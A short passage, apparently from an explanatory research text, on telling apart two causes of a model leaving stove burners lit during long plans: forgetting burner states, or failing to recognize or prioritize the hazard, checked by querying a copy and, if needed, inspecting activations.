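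If the copy's wrong answers and the original's missed burners both increased as the plan grew, the likely cause would be that the model forgot the burners' states. If the copy kept answering correctly while the original left more burners lit, a better explanation would be that the original didn't recognize the hazard or didn't give it priority. A correct answer from the copy wouldn't show whether the original had worked out the burner's state without being asked. Determining that would require examining the original's activations.
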